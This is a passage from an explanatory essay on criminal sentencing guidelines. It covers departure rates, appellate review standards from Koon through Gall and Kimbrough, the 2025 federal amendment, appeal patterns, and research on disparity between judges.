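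The departure rate can also change when a state changes what counts as a departure. In 2005, Minnesota widened its sentencing ranges after court rulings required juries to find the facts behind upward departures, so some sentences that would once have counted as departures then counted as compliance. Until 2015, the state also recorded an upward departure when a defendant asked to serve a prison term instead of probation, and such requests made up 85 percent of one category of departures.

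Virginia's guidelines are voluntary. A judge must announce in court that the worksheets have been reviewed and must explain any departure in writing, but a defendant cannot appeal on the ground that the judge ignored the guidelines. Yet judges have agreed with the recommendation more than 75 percent of the time in over half a million felony cases, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

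Virginia judges most likely follow the guidelines so often because the recommendations mostly match what judges were already doing. For nonviolent offenders with no violent record, recommended terms are based on the time similar people served before the state abolished parole in 1995. The match is looser for violent offenders, whose recommended terms can be up to six times the historical ones. Virginia's legislature also elects judges and decides whether to reelect them, which gives judges a reason to follow the guidelines even though no higher court will enforce them.

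Virginia's other set of guidelines, for people who violate probation, supports this explanation. For several years from fiscal 2014, judges agreed with only about 55 percent of its recommendations. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *VCSC Newsletter Spring 2022* (2022) reported that the rate rose in the first half of fiscal 2022. The same courts used both sets of guidelines and were equally free to ignore either, so a difference of 20 points or more has to come from the rules or the cases.

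A legislature may also have more reason to bind judges when it wants to change how they sentence, and those judges may dislike the strict rules it writes. In that case, strict systems would show more departures even if strictness itself made judges more obedient.

In England and Wales, the Sentencing Act 2020 requires courts to follow the guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines, surveyed Crown Court judges from 2010 to 2015 and generally found well over nine in ten sentences within range. That survey has ended, so England has no current rate to compare with the American ones. English ranges are also far wider than American federal ones, so judges seldom need to depart from them. A judge must stay within the range for the whole offence, which for street robbery runs from a community order to 12 years in prison.

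The table's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the guidelines bind judges. Minnesota and Virginia are only a few points apart, and their figures use different definitions and cover different periods. Counting prosecution-backed sentences as compliance would raise the federal figure from 51.5 to 76.6 percent, moving the federal courts from last place to about level with Virginia.

### What a high or low rate can mean

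Minnesota's commission says that its recommendations describe "the typical case", and that departing from them in an unusual case can therefore make punishment more proportionate. But it also warns that a high departure rate can be a sign of inconsistency or of problems in the guidelines.

American Experiment, a conservative policy group in Minnesota, blames judges for the departures. Its article *Report to the Minnesota Legislature reveals a troubling lack of judicial adherence* calls it "backwards" that many commissioners seem to want guidelines that match what judges do. The group would tighten the departure process instead. It has a point about measurement, since rewriting a rule to fit current practice raises compliance without changing the sentences judges impose. The commission has since completed a long review of the guidelines, and its *2026 Report to the Legislature* submits a package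 of changes.

Some departures in Minnesota may reflect faults in the guidelines. From 2015 to 2024, judges gave a stayed sentence in 55 percent of second-degree assault cases where the guidelines recommended prison. A recommendation that judges reject in most cases is unlikely to suit the typical one. In drug cases that ended in prison, judges went below the recommended term 27 percent of the time before a 2016 reform of drug sentencing and 18 percent afterwards. The commission thinks the reform partly explains the decline.

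Other figures better support the complaint about judges. Among people sent to prison in 2024, 31 percent in the Minneapolis district got less than the recommended term, compared with 6 percent in the district that includes Rochester. If the guidelines were simply too harsh, judges everywhere would presumably depart from them. The commission cautions, though, that districts differ in their crimes, charging and plea bargains.

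The model from the previous section shows why no single departure rate can settle this. We can apply the model to the robber's range of 57 to 71 months, using the same invented numbers and assuming that the judges' estimates follow a bell curve.

| Guideline | Judges | Outside the range | Above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Give their own view its best weight | 9% | 4% / 4% |
| Sound | Ignore the guideline | 42% | 21% / 21% |
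| Six months too low | Give their own view its best weight | 31% | 28% / 3% |
| Six months too low | Ignore the guideline | 52% | 45% / 7% |
| Either | Always follow the guideline | 0% | 0% / 0% |

A departure rate of 31 percent could mean that good judges are correcting a bad rule, or that overconfident judges are making worse decisions than the rule would. A rate of zero doesn't show whether the rule is good. Override rates for algorithms are ambiguous in the same way.

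The direction of departures is more informative. If a guideline range is sound and judges differ from it only at random, they should go above and below it about equally often. In federal immigration cases in 2025, they nearly did, with 1.2 downward variances for every upward one. For all other crimes the ratio was about 12 to 1, and for drug trafficking it was 25 to 1. (These counts include downward variances that prosecutors backed.) Random disagreement cannot produce such lopsided ratios. Either the ranges are too high for those crimes, or judges as a group are too lenient. The counts cannot show which, because that depends on what the right sentence is.

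The judges' stated reasons give limited insight into why they depart from the guidelines. In 2025 they gave almost 100,000 reasons for 17,687 downward variances, more than five per case. The most common was the defendant's history and characteristics, which could cover nearly anything. The second was the need to reflect the seriousness of the offence and promote respect for the law, which was also the most common reason for going above the range. General complaints about the guideline itself were too rare to be listed separately in the table of downward variances, where the cut-off was 480 mentions. Judges may seldom object to the guideline itself, or they may find it safer to write about the defendant.

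To tell whether departures come from unusual cases or unusual judges, researchers need to compare judges who are randomly assigned cases from the same pool. If the cases explain the departures, these judges should depart at similar rates and in similar cases. Independent judges could also review a sample of files without knowing the outcome and say whether they would have departed.

A low departure rate needs a different test, because it could mean either that judges agree with good recommendations or that they approve whatever they receive. The test is how often they follow recommendations that are wrong. Virginia may already hold the data for this. It received 19,798 guideline worksheets in fiscal 2024, and 1,350 of them contained errors or omissions that affected the recommendation or its analysis, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2024). If judges agreed with miscalculated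 recommendations as often as with correct ones, much of the state's high compliance would be approval without checking, while a lower rate of agreement would mean that at least some judges were checking the recommendation against the case.

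## The legal tests for departing and how appeal courts apply them

A judge's freedom to depart from the guideline range depends on both the legal test the judge must meet and the standard of review, which sets how far an appeal court defers to the judge's decision. Under de novo review, the appeal judges decide the question afresh. Under review for abuse of discretion, they reverse only if the trial judge made a legal error, relied on clearly wrong facts or chose an unreasonable sentence. A judge can therefore have more freedom under a strict test with deferential review than under a loose test with de novo review.

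Congress and the Supreme Court changed one or both of these rules several times in twenty years.

| From | What a judge had to show to leave the range | How closely appeal courts checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered | Afresh on whether the ground could count; with deference on the facts and the size of the departure |
| 1996 (*Koon*) | The same | For abuse of discretion |
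| 2003 (PROTECT Act) | The same, with tighter limits on departing | Afresh |
| 2005 (*Booker*) | That the sentence serves the general purposes of sentencing | For reasonableness |
| 2007 (*Rita* and *Gall*) | The same, with stronger reasons for a larger variance | For abuse of discretion; a court may presume that a within-range sentence is reasonable |
| 2007 (*Kimbrough*) | Disagreement with the guideline's policy can be enough | Perhaps more closely if the judge relies on policy alone |

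### Cases outside the heartland

The Sentencing Reform Act let a judge depart only if the case had some feature whose type or strength the Commission had "not adequately taken into consideration" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines*). The Commission wrote each guideline for a "heartland" of typical cases, so a judge who wanted to depart had to explain why the case lay outside it. A judge could not depart because of the bank robber's gun, since the guideline already added five levels for it, but might have done so if an accomplice had used a threat to force the robber to take part.

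The manual sorted possible reasons into groups, and the judge's task depended on the group:

- Forbidden factors, such as the defendant's socio-economic status, could never justify a departure.
- Encouraged factors, such as provocation by the victim, could justify one if the guideline had not already counted them.
- Discouraged factors, such as family responsibilities or a record of military service, could justify one only if they were present to an exceptional degree.
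- For factors that the manual did not mention, the judge had to work out from the structure of the guidelines whether the case was unusual enough. The Commission expected such departures to be "highly infrequent".

At first, most appeal courts reviewed departures in three parts. They deferred to the trial judge on the facts and on the size of the departure, but decided for themselves whether the ground for departing could take a case out of the heartland. That question often settled the appeal, because a departure without a permitted ground fails whatever its size.

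### *Koon* and the police officers who beat Rodney King

The Supreme Court reconsidered this arrangement in *Koon v. United States* (1996). A jury had convicted two Los Angeles police officers, Stacey Koon and Laurence Powell, of violating Rodney King's civil rights by beating him. Their guideline range was 70 to 87 months. The trial judge lowered their offense level by five because King's own conduct had helped provoke the assault. He lowered it by three more for a combination of reasons: the officers were likely targets for abuse in prison, they would lose their careers, they had been prosecuted in both state and federal court, and they were unlikely to reoffend. The range fell to 30 to 37 months, and each officer got 30.

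The federal appeal court for the western states reviewed the departures de novo and rejected all of them. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that the appeal court should have asked whether the trial judge abused his discretion. The government had argued that de novo review would protect against disparity between judges. Kennedy accepted that Congress worried about disparity, but found that it also meant trial judges to keep much of their traditional discretion. He treated whether a case is unusual as a mostly factual question. Provocation by a victim, for example, can be mild or severe, and can come seconds or hours before the crime, so a general ruling that provocation counts would do little to settle other cases.

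Trial judges also see far more guideline cases than appeal judges do, which helps them recognise an unusual one. In 1994, about 94 percent of guideline sentences were not appealed.

Kennedy saw no reason for appeal courts to defer to trial judges on guideline calculations, which they can check equally well, and a legal mistake is by definition an abuse of discretion. The Court therefore rejected two of the trial judge's grounds for departing. The officers' loss of their jobs did not make the case unusual, because an official who uses public power to commit a crime can expect to lose the job, and their low risk of reoffending was already part of their criminal history category. The Court accepted provocation, the danger in prison and the double prosecution as grounds. It sent the case back because the trial judge had said that none of the four lesser grounds would have been enough alone.

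Justice David Souter agreed with the standard but disagreed with part of how the Court applied it. The officers were in danger in prison largely because the film of the beating had caused such outrage. He reasoned that if this danger justified a shorter sentence, more shocking crimes would be punished less because they attract more publicity. His objection shows that a deferential reviewer may let through a departure based on a fact that is unusual but a poor reason for leniency.

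The U.S. Sentencing Commission added *Koon*'s language to its commentary on departures. Deference also disadvantages trial judges, because an appeal court that only asks whether a decision was tolerable sets less precedent about which decisions are right. Gillespie (2004), in *Constrained Justice*, found that appeal decisions before *Koon* had given trial judges meaningful guidance.

### Seven years of deference, then a reversal

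Downward departures became more common, and the Department of Justice complained. In 2003 Congress responded with the Feeney Amendment, which the House added to the PROTECT Act, a law mainly about child abduction and abuse. The amendment restricted departures further and required appeal courts to review them de novo. Goldstein (2004), in *What Feeney Got Right*, defended the new standard and described the dispute as part of a long war between Congress and federal judges over how far judges could tailor sentences.

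Congress may have misread the rise in departures and tightened review partly in response to a change in the cases. *Have Federal Judges Changed Their Sentencing Practices* (Schanzenbach, 2005) found that changes in the types and seriousness of offences, the districts that heard them and the defendants' characteristics explained much of the rise. Average prison terms had hardly changed, and the growing number of judges appointed by Democratic presidents had no visible effect on departures or prison terms.

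### From *Booker* to *Gall*

The new standard lasted less than two years. The Supreme Court's decision in *Booker* (2005) began from the constitutional right to a jury. Under binding guidelines, a judge's own finding could raise the highest sentence the law allowed. Even if the bank robber had never admitted to showing a gun, a judge who found it more likely than not that he had shown one could raise his binding range from 33–41 months to 57–71 months.

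The Court chose to make the guidelines advisory rather than require juries to find such facts. Baron-Evans and Stith explain in *Booker Rules* (2012) that the Court cut two provisions from the Act. One bound judges to the range except on limited grounds, and the other had appeal courts enforce those limits. Judges still had to consider the range, but the governing test became the statute's list of general purposes and factors, such as just punishment, deterrence and the defendant's history. Appeal courts would ask whether the sentence was reasonable.

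In *Rita* (2007), the Court decided by eight votes to one that an appeal court may presume a within-range sentence to be reasonable, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Legal Issues*. When the Commission and the trial judge separately arrive at similar sentences, their agreement is some evidence that the sentence is reasonable. That evidence is weaker when the judge simply adopts the range, so the trial judge may not use the presumption. Appeal courts may choose whether to use it, but they may not presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable.

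The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gall v. United States* (2007) dealt with sentences outside the range. As a college student, Brian Gall had sold ecstasy for seven months and made over $30,000. He then left the conspiracy, stopped using drugs, finished his degree and started a building business. Prosecutors charged him three and a half years after he left. His range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation.

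The appeal court called this a "100% downward variance" and reversed it, because it saw no extraordinary circumstances to justify so large a change. It required the strength of the justification to be proportional to the distance from the range. The Supreme Court restored the probation sentence by seven votes to two.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, raised practical objections to measuring distance in percentages. Probation is always 100 percent below a prison range, whether the range is one month or a hundred years. Percentages also exaggerate departures from low ranges. A judge who gives the bank robber 40 months goes 17 months below the bottom of his range, a cut of 30 percent. A judge who gives 5 months when the range is 10 to 16 goes only 5 months below, but the cut is 50 percent. The other half of the formula is even harder to apply, because nobody has a way of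 deciding whether leaving a conspiracy is worth more or less than 30 percent.

Stevens nevertheless found it "uncontroversial" that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. Appeal courts may therefore consider the size of a departure, but they may not use a formula to judge it or require extraordinary facts. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. The rule is hard to apply because an appeal judge who thinks a large departure is poorly justified must still explain why that is more than ordinary disagreement with the trial judge.

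The Court divided the review into two stages. The appeal court first looks for procedural errors, such as a miscalculated range, a clearly wrong finding of fact, or a missing explanation. It then considers whether the length of the sentence is reasonable, and on this question it must defer to the trial judge. Stevens repeated the justification from *Koon* that the trial judge sees the witnesses and the defendant and has sentenced many other defendants. Federal trial judges then averaged 117 sentences a year, and Gall's judge had imposed more than 990 in his career.

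The appeal court's complaints about Gall's sentence show how the two approaches differ. It thought the trial judge had given "too much weight" to Gall's leaving the conspiracy and "too much emphasis" to his later rehabilitation. Under deferential review, objecting to how a judge weighed the facts is not enough to overturn a sentence. The trial judge had checked the sentences of others in the conspiracy and learned that two of them, who got 30 and 35 months, had not left it voluntarily, so he could explain why Gall deserved a different sentence.

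### "This case is unusual" and "this rule is wrong"

Gall's judge relied mostly on facts about Gall, but a judge can also think that a guideline is mistaken for everyone it covers. *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Gall*, concerned the most disputed guideline of this kind. Under that guideline, a crack cocaine dealer faced the same sentence as someone dealing in 100 times as much powder cocaine.

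Derrick Kimbrough's guideline range was 228 to 270 months. The trial judge thought the ratio between crack and powder cocaine had made the range excessive and gave him 180 months, the lowest term the statutes allowed. The appeal court vacated that sentence. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the appeal court's precedent made any sentence outside the range automatically unreasonable if it was based on disagreement with the ratio. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and upheld the sentence.

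Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added the qualification that, ordinarily, "closer review may be in order" when a judge departs because of a policy disagreement, the New York Times reported. She reasoned that the judge knows the defendant better than the Commission does, so a finding that this defendant is unusual deserves the most respect. But the Commission can draw on national data and its own research staff, so a judge has no such advantage when concluding that the Commission has misjudged a whole class of crimes.

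In the model from the second section, an unusual case involves U, the case-specific error, and a wrong rule involves B, the shared error. A judge can learn little about B from one robber's file. Correcting for B changes every robbery sentence, for the better if the judge's estimate is right and for the worse if it is wrong. If judges act on different estimates, the same crime will bring different sentences in neighbouring courtrooms.

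Ginsburg did not apply closer review to the crack ratio, because the Commission had not used its expertise there. It had tied its drug ranges to the mandatory minimums that Congress had set instead of studying past sentences. The Commission had also criticised the ratio, and amended guidelines for crack took effect while the case was pending. The case for deferring to a rule-maker is weaker when it has not done the work that normally justifies deference.

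About a year later, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) confirmed in *Spears v. United States* that judges could reject the ratio even for an ordinary defendant. They also had to be able to apply another ratio in its place, or the power to reject it would mean little. The Court feared that judges would otherwise either treat the old ratio as binding or keep varying from it while giving other explanations.

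That second danger applies to any system that accepts facts about a case more readily than objections to a rule. An overseer who thinks the rule is wrong has a reason to cite the facts of the case instead, and a reviewer may not be able to detect the real motive. Federal judges rarely list disagreement with a guideline among their reasons for downward variances, as noted in the previous section, and this may be partly because they expect closer review if they do.

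Many reasons are partly about the individual case and partly an objection to the rule. Gall's judge cited research suggesting that the brain may not finish developing until about age 25. That applies to every 21-year-old, so it looks like a claim that the guidelines give youth too little weight. The appeal court objected that the research did not show whether Gall had acted on impulse. The Supreme Court accepted the argument because Gall's conduct had changed so sharply as he grew older, which connected the general claim to his own history. A reviewer can tell the two types of reason apart by asking how many other people under the same rule the reason would cover. If it covers most of them, the overseer is objecting to the rule.

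Before *Booker*, judges had to leave such objections to the Commission. In *Koon*, the government asked the Supreme Court to declare that some factors could never justify a departure, and Kennedy replied that only the Commission could ban a factor outright. He gave the example of an appeal court that had upheld a lower sentence for a man whose small size, youthful looks and bisexuality put him at risk in prison. The Commission apparently responded by adding physique to the list of discouraged factors, but it did not forbid judges to consider it.

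Nancy Gertner, a former federal trial judge, argues in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* (2021) that appeal courts have since largely failed to criticise the guidelines or develop principles for sentences outside them, though they were well placed to do both. She thinks stronger criticism from judges could have made the Commission justify its ranges with studies and data, as other agencies must justify their rules. Her argument supports a different kind of closer review, in which appeal courts examine the guideline as well as the judge's decision to depart from it. A court that asks only whether the judge abused his discretion seldom needs to examine the guideline.

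### Written reasons

Appeal courts can check a judge's reasons for departing only if those reasons are recorded. The Sentencing Reform Act required judges to state their reasons, and the PROTECT Act later required them to put specific reasons in writing as well, which they now do on a standard form. In *Gall*, the Supreme Court treated a failure to explain the sentence adequately, including any deviation from the guideline range, as a procedural error in itself. An appeal court can therefore send a case back for a missing explanation without deciding whether the sentence was too long or too short.

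The judge who sentenced Gall made a long statement at the hearing, filed a detailed memorandum and listed his main reasons in the judgment: Gall's withdrawal from the conspiracy, his degree and business, his family's support, his lack of a criminal record and his age. That record made the sentence easier to defend, because the appeal court could dispute the weight of each reason but could not claim that the judge had overlooked the main issues.

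Congress also meant the Commission to learn from these reasons when it revised the guidelines. Baron-Evans and Stith argue that this process broke down while the guidelines were mandatory and has worked better since *Booker*. Both have a stake in the debate, since Baron-Evans advised federal defenders and Stith had long criticised the mandatory system. They also cite a 2010 survey in which 75 percent of federal trial judges preferred the advisory guidelines and only 3 percent preferred the old mandatory ones. Judges' preference is not the best evidence that they should have this discretion, since they are the ones who hold it.

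The duty to explain also makes departing more work than complying. A judge can usually justify a within-range sentence briefly, because the Commission has already supplied much of the reasoning. The extra work should discourage departures based on a passing mood, but it could equally discourage a busy judge from making a good one.

### The amendment of November 2025

After *Booker*, judges could sentence outside the guideline range in two ways. They could grant a departure on a ground in the guidelines manual, or a variance based on the general factors in the sentencing statute. The manual required them to calculate the range, then consider departures, and then consider the statutory factors.

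Most judges came to prefer variances, which had fewer conditions. The rules required judges to warn the parties before departing on a ground that nobody had raised, but in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this requirement did not apply to variances. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) cites the decision as a direct cause of the further shift away from departures. By 2025, departures mattered little on appeal. Among the appealed sentences that judges had set above the range, or below it without the prosecution's backing, 1,014 were variances and 87 were departures.

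In November 2025 the Commission removed the middle step, so judges now calculate the range and then consider the statutory factors. Defendants who help prosecutors can still receive reductions, though in another form, and early disposition reductions are now part of calculating the range. The Commission deleted most other departures, along with the policy statements that discouraged judges from relying on particular personal characteristics.

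The U.S. Sentencing Commission intended the change to be "outcome neutral" (*Simplification Summary Chart*, 2025). Judges who would have relied on a fact to justify a departure can rely on the same fact for a variance. The deletion does not mean that the Commission now thinks those facts irrelevant, and an appendix preserves the old provisions.

Outcomes could still change. The manual used to state that family responsibilities were not ordinarily relevant to sentencing. That statement had little legal force after *Booker*, but it may have influenced some judges who were considering a lower sentence for that reason. The old list also gave judges and appeal courts a shared vocabulary for unusual cases. Without it, an appeal court can judge a reason only against the statute's broad purposes, and almost any serious reason fits one of them.

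### Whether judges respond to the standard of review

Congress and the Supreme Court changed the standard of review at known dates, so researchers can compare sentences before and after to test whether trial judges ignore it.

*Do Standards of Review Matter* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) tests whether the prospect of reversal restrains trial judges. If it does, judges with different outlooks should sentence more alike under strict review than under deferential review. The study compared judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents across periods of strict (de novo) and deferential review. Democratic appointees were more lenient, and the gap between the two groups grew significantly when review was deferential. Fischman and Schanzenbach conclude that the prospect of reversal does constrain trial judges.

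Measuring the gap between the two groups of judges has an advantage over measuring the average sentence. If crime changes or Congress raises penalties, sentences may rise under both groups, but much of that shared rise won't affect the gap. The comparison is less reliable if something else affects the two groups differently at the same time. *Koon* best isolates the effect of appellate review, because it changed the standard of review but not the test for departing. *Booker* changed both at once, so a wider gap after 2005 could come from advisory ranges, weaker review or the two together.

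The same study found that judges appointed before the guidelines existed hardly responded to the standard of review. They departed more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees, and the standard made no significant difference to that gap. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review restrains judges more if they respect the system behind it. The older judges had sentenced without guidelines and may have resented them. They also had life tenure, so a reversal meant only some embarrassment and a second hearing.

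Freeborn and Hartmann (2009), in *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior*, studied the PROTECT Act's Feeney Amendment using all federal sentences from 1999 to 2004. They compared sentences before and after the amendment, controlling for the type of offence, the district, and the defendant's criminal history and demographic characteristics. The amendment reduced the probability of a downward departure by 5 percent and lengthened prison sentences by about two months. They also checked whether judges who could no longer depart reached the same sentence by finding a lower offence level or a shorter criminal history, and found no evidence of this.

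The two results are hard to reconcile. Even if the 5 percent means five fewer departures in every hundred sentences, each lost departure would have to add 40 months to a sentence to raise the average by two months. The median downward variance in 2025 was only 17 months. So fewer departures probably explain only part of the increase. Judges may also have made smaller departures or chosen higher points within the range, and other changes in those years may have lengthened sentences.

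A before-and-after comparison also cannot show which part of the amendment mattered, since Congress limited departures and tightened review together. Ulmer and Light (2011) recount a 2006 Commission report, which found that sentencing changed somewhat under the PROTECT Act and then moved back towards its earlier pattern after *Booker*. This reversal gives some support to the view that the law caused the change, since a trend with an unrelated cause would have been less likely to reverse when the law did.

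Together, the studies suggest that stricter review has a modest effect. Two months is small compared with the gap of more than 17 years between some judges' sentences for the same case before the guidelines, but an extra two months for every federal defendant adds up to thousands of years in prison.

### Who appeals

An appeal court can correct a sentence only if someone appeals. In fiscal year 2025, appeal courts disposed of 2,815 appeals by defendants against their original sentences, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Type and Disposition of Appeals Cases*. They affirmed 1,997, reversed 228 (8.1 percent) and dismissed 503. The rest had mixed results or went back to the trial court. Appeals are commonly dismissed because many defendants give up the right to appeal as part of a plea deal. Excluding dismissals, the reversal rate was about 10 percent.

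The government appealed 14 sentences. It won 11 outright and one in part.

In the same year, judges sentenced 12,282 defendants below the range without the prosecution's backing, almost 900 for each government appeal. Prosecutors had formally objected to the defence's request in 5,771 of those cases, so they almost never appealed even when they had argued against the lower sentence in court. A judge who goes below the range against the prosecution's wishes therefore runs very little risk of reversal.

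Sentences above the range are much more likely to reach an appeal court.

| Sentence | Share of all sentences | Share of appealed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| Below it, with the prosecution's backing | 25.2% | 10.0% |
| Below it, without that backing | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| Above it | 4.8% | 15.4% |

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, upward variances alone were 4.4 percent of all sentences but 13.6 percent of those appealed. They are overrepresented because a defendant who gets more than the guidelines recommend has a grievance and an obvious argument. Defendants whose lower sentences had the prosecution's support seldom had either.

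These ratios are rough. Many appeals that ended in 2025 concerned sentences from earlier years, and the Commission searched its records back to 1989 to match appeals with sentences. Some of the 14 government appeals may have disputed how the judge calculated the range rather than a variance. The figures also do not separate reversals for a wrong calculation, a missing explanation, or an unreasonably long or short sentence. The count excludes another 512 appeals because the Commission did not know their type.

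Appealed cases also involved longer sentences, with a median of 120 months compared with 18 months for all federal sentences. Immigration crimes made up 37.7 percent of all cases but only 7.9 percent of sentence appeals, probably because the median immigration sentence was five months and would often end before the appeal did. This helps explain why defendants sentenced below the range without the prosecution's support appealed disproportionately often. Many still faced long terms, and a judge can start from a range that is too high and then go below it.

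Selection also explains most of the difference in success rates. A defendant facing ten years in prison has good reason to try even a weak argument. The government needs approval from senior Department of Justice lawyers to pursue a sentencing appeal, and they have to consider how a bad precedent would affect every other case, so they can pick the few appeals they expect to win. The government's 11 wins in 14 therefore don't show that appeal courts favour prosecutors, or that they would reverse most of the other 12,000 lenient sentences if those were appealed.

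Review may influence sentencing even when few defendants win their appeals, because judges can avoid sentences they expect to be reversed. Fischman and Schanzenbach's results imply that they do. But the reversal rate varies widely between appeal courts, although all of them apply *Gall*. The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, reversed 10 of 351 defendants' appeals, or 2.8 percent. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, the Carolinas and the Virginias, reversed 55 of 386, or 14.2 percent. Different cases and trial judges may account for some of the gap, but the appeal courts may also interpret deference differently.

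Because the parties decide what an appeal court reviews, appeals mainly guard against excessive severity. They offer little protection against excessive leniency, and almost none against a bad recommendation that suits both sides. If the prosecutor and the defendant agree on a sentence, or neither notices that the sentencing range was wrong, neither will appeal.

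## What happened to sentencing disparity when discretion changed

Appeal courts review too few sentences to show whether guidelines made judges more consistent, so researchers compare judges directly. The ideal comparison would have every judge in a courthouse sentence the same defendant. Random assignment of cases comes close, and most federal courts use it to share out the work and stop lawyers from picking a favourable judge. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) reports that clerks in some courts drew judges' names from a deck of cards shuffled in the dark. By the 1990s many courts had switched to software.

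Over a few hundred cases, two judges in the same courthouse should get about the same mix of armed robbers, first offenders and remorseful defendants, and even of traits that no database records. If their average sentences still differ, the cause is probably the judges. The difference is easiest to compare as a share of the local average:

interjudge gap = (harsher judge's average − milder judge's average) / courthouse average

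If the two judges average 33 and 27 months and the courthouse averages 30, the gap is 20 percent.

Part of any gap between judges' average sentences is due to chance, because some judges happen to draw more serious cases. In 1986–87, the raw averages of two judges in the same office typically differed by about 31 percent. When Anderson and colleagues randomly reassigned the same sentences among the judges, which removed any real differences between them, the gap was still about 24 percent. They therefore used a statistical model that accounts for chance and estimated the true gap at 17 percent.

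Comparing judges' average sentences also misses pattern noise, which is disagreement over which cases deserve harsher sentences. Suppose one judge gives robbers 80 months and fraudsters 20, while a colleague gives both 50. If the two crimes are equally common, the judges' averages match, but a robber gets 30 months more from the first judge than from the second. *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) calls the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg". It cites an estimate for northern California before the guidelines, in which judges' overall severity explained 2.3 percent of the variation in sentences and their disagreements over particular kinds of cases explained another 9 percent.

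Researchers can instead compare similar cases, but they have to decide what counts as similar. In 1991 the Sentencing Commission matched cases on the facts its own guidelines treat as relevant, and found that disparity had fallen. Anderson and colleagues object that the result showed only that judges were following the guidelines.

### The narrowing after 1987

Anderson and colleagues analysed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993. They left out offices that had too few regular judges or did not seem to assign cases at random, which removed almost three quarters of all federal cases. In 1986–87, just before the guidelines took effect, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 they differed by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percent because the average sentence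 rose from 29 to 35 months (counting acquittals and dismissals as zero).

Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, compared how much of the variation in sentences depended on the judge in 1984–85 and in 1994–95. That share fell from 2.32 to 1.24 percent among 42 judges who served in both periods, and from 2.40 to 1.64 percent among all the judges in 41 cities.

These shares look small because sentences range from probation to life in prison, mostly for good reasons. The judge still made a sentence about eight months longer or shorter, and the guidelines hardly changed that. The effect went from 7.87 to 7.61 months for the 42 judges, and from 8.89 to 9.69 months for the larger group.

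The conversion formula explains how the share could nearly halve while the months stayed the same:

judge effect in months = √(judges' share × total variation in sentences)

For the 42 judges, the published figures imply that the standard deviation of all sentences grew from about 52 months to 68, so the same eight months became a smaller share of the total. Without that growth, the judges' share would have fallen only to about 2.2 percent.

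Gaps between judges can be measured in months or in percent, and both measures are valid. If Congress doubled every sentence and judges otherwise behaved the same, the gaps would double in months but stay the same in percent. The percentage gap better shows whether judges came to agree more, while the gap in months shows how much extra time a defendant can get from a harsher judge. During the guidelines era, the gaps shrank in percentage terms, but longer sentences offset most of the benefit to defendants.

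The improvement was also uneven. The judges' share of the variation fell from 7.5 to 4.6 percent in drug cases, but rose from 5.9 to 10.4 percent in immigration cases and from 15.8 to 18.9 percent in robbery cases. In twelve cities, Hofer and colleagues could measure a reliable judge effect in both periods. Disparity fell in seven of these cities, rose in three and hardly changed in two.

The guidelines may not have caused all of the narrowing. The largest drop came between 1986–87 and 1988–89, yet about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines. Congress had passed mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially.

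Parole also complicates the comparison. Before 1987, parole officials set release dates using a grid much like the later sentencing table, so two robbers with very different announced sentences might have served similar terms. Hofer and colleagues found that judges in that period had less influence over time served than over the sentences they announced. The guidelines may have increased the consistency of announced sentences more than that of time served.

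### The widening after *Booker*

Once *Booker* made the guidelines advisory in 2005, researchers could test whether more discretion increased disparity. Ryan Scott published the first such study in 2010, using 2,262 sentences by ten judges in the Boston federal courthouse. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013) reports his finding that, in cases without a mandatory minimum, the gap between the average sentences of lenient and harsh judges grew to more than two years. Some judges sentenced below the guideline range about 16 percent of the time, as they had before *Booker*, while others now did so in up to 53 percent of cases.

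Ten judges are too few to represent the country, and Yang found that disparity rose more in Boston than in the average courthouse. Scott also warned that the last-period model for cases without a mandatory minimum fell well short of statistical significance.

Yang then studied the whole country by linking the Commission's sentencing records to the names of judges. In the published article (2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang concludes that disparity between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory. The 2013 working paper gives figures for four periods, based on 270,334 cases in 163 courthouses. Yang included a courthouse only if its judges received similar mixes of defendants by age, sex, race, education and number of dependants, as they should when cases are assigned at random.

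The table compares an average judge with one a standard deviation away, who is more extreme in that direction than about five in six colleagues. The last column leaves out reductions for helping prosecutors.

| Period | Longer sentence from a harsher judge, all cases | The same, with no mandatory minimum charged | Extra chance of a below-range sentence from a more lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
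| To April 2003: binding range, deferential review | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005: binding range, de novo review | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007: after *Booker* | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 to September 2009: after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

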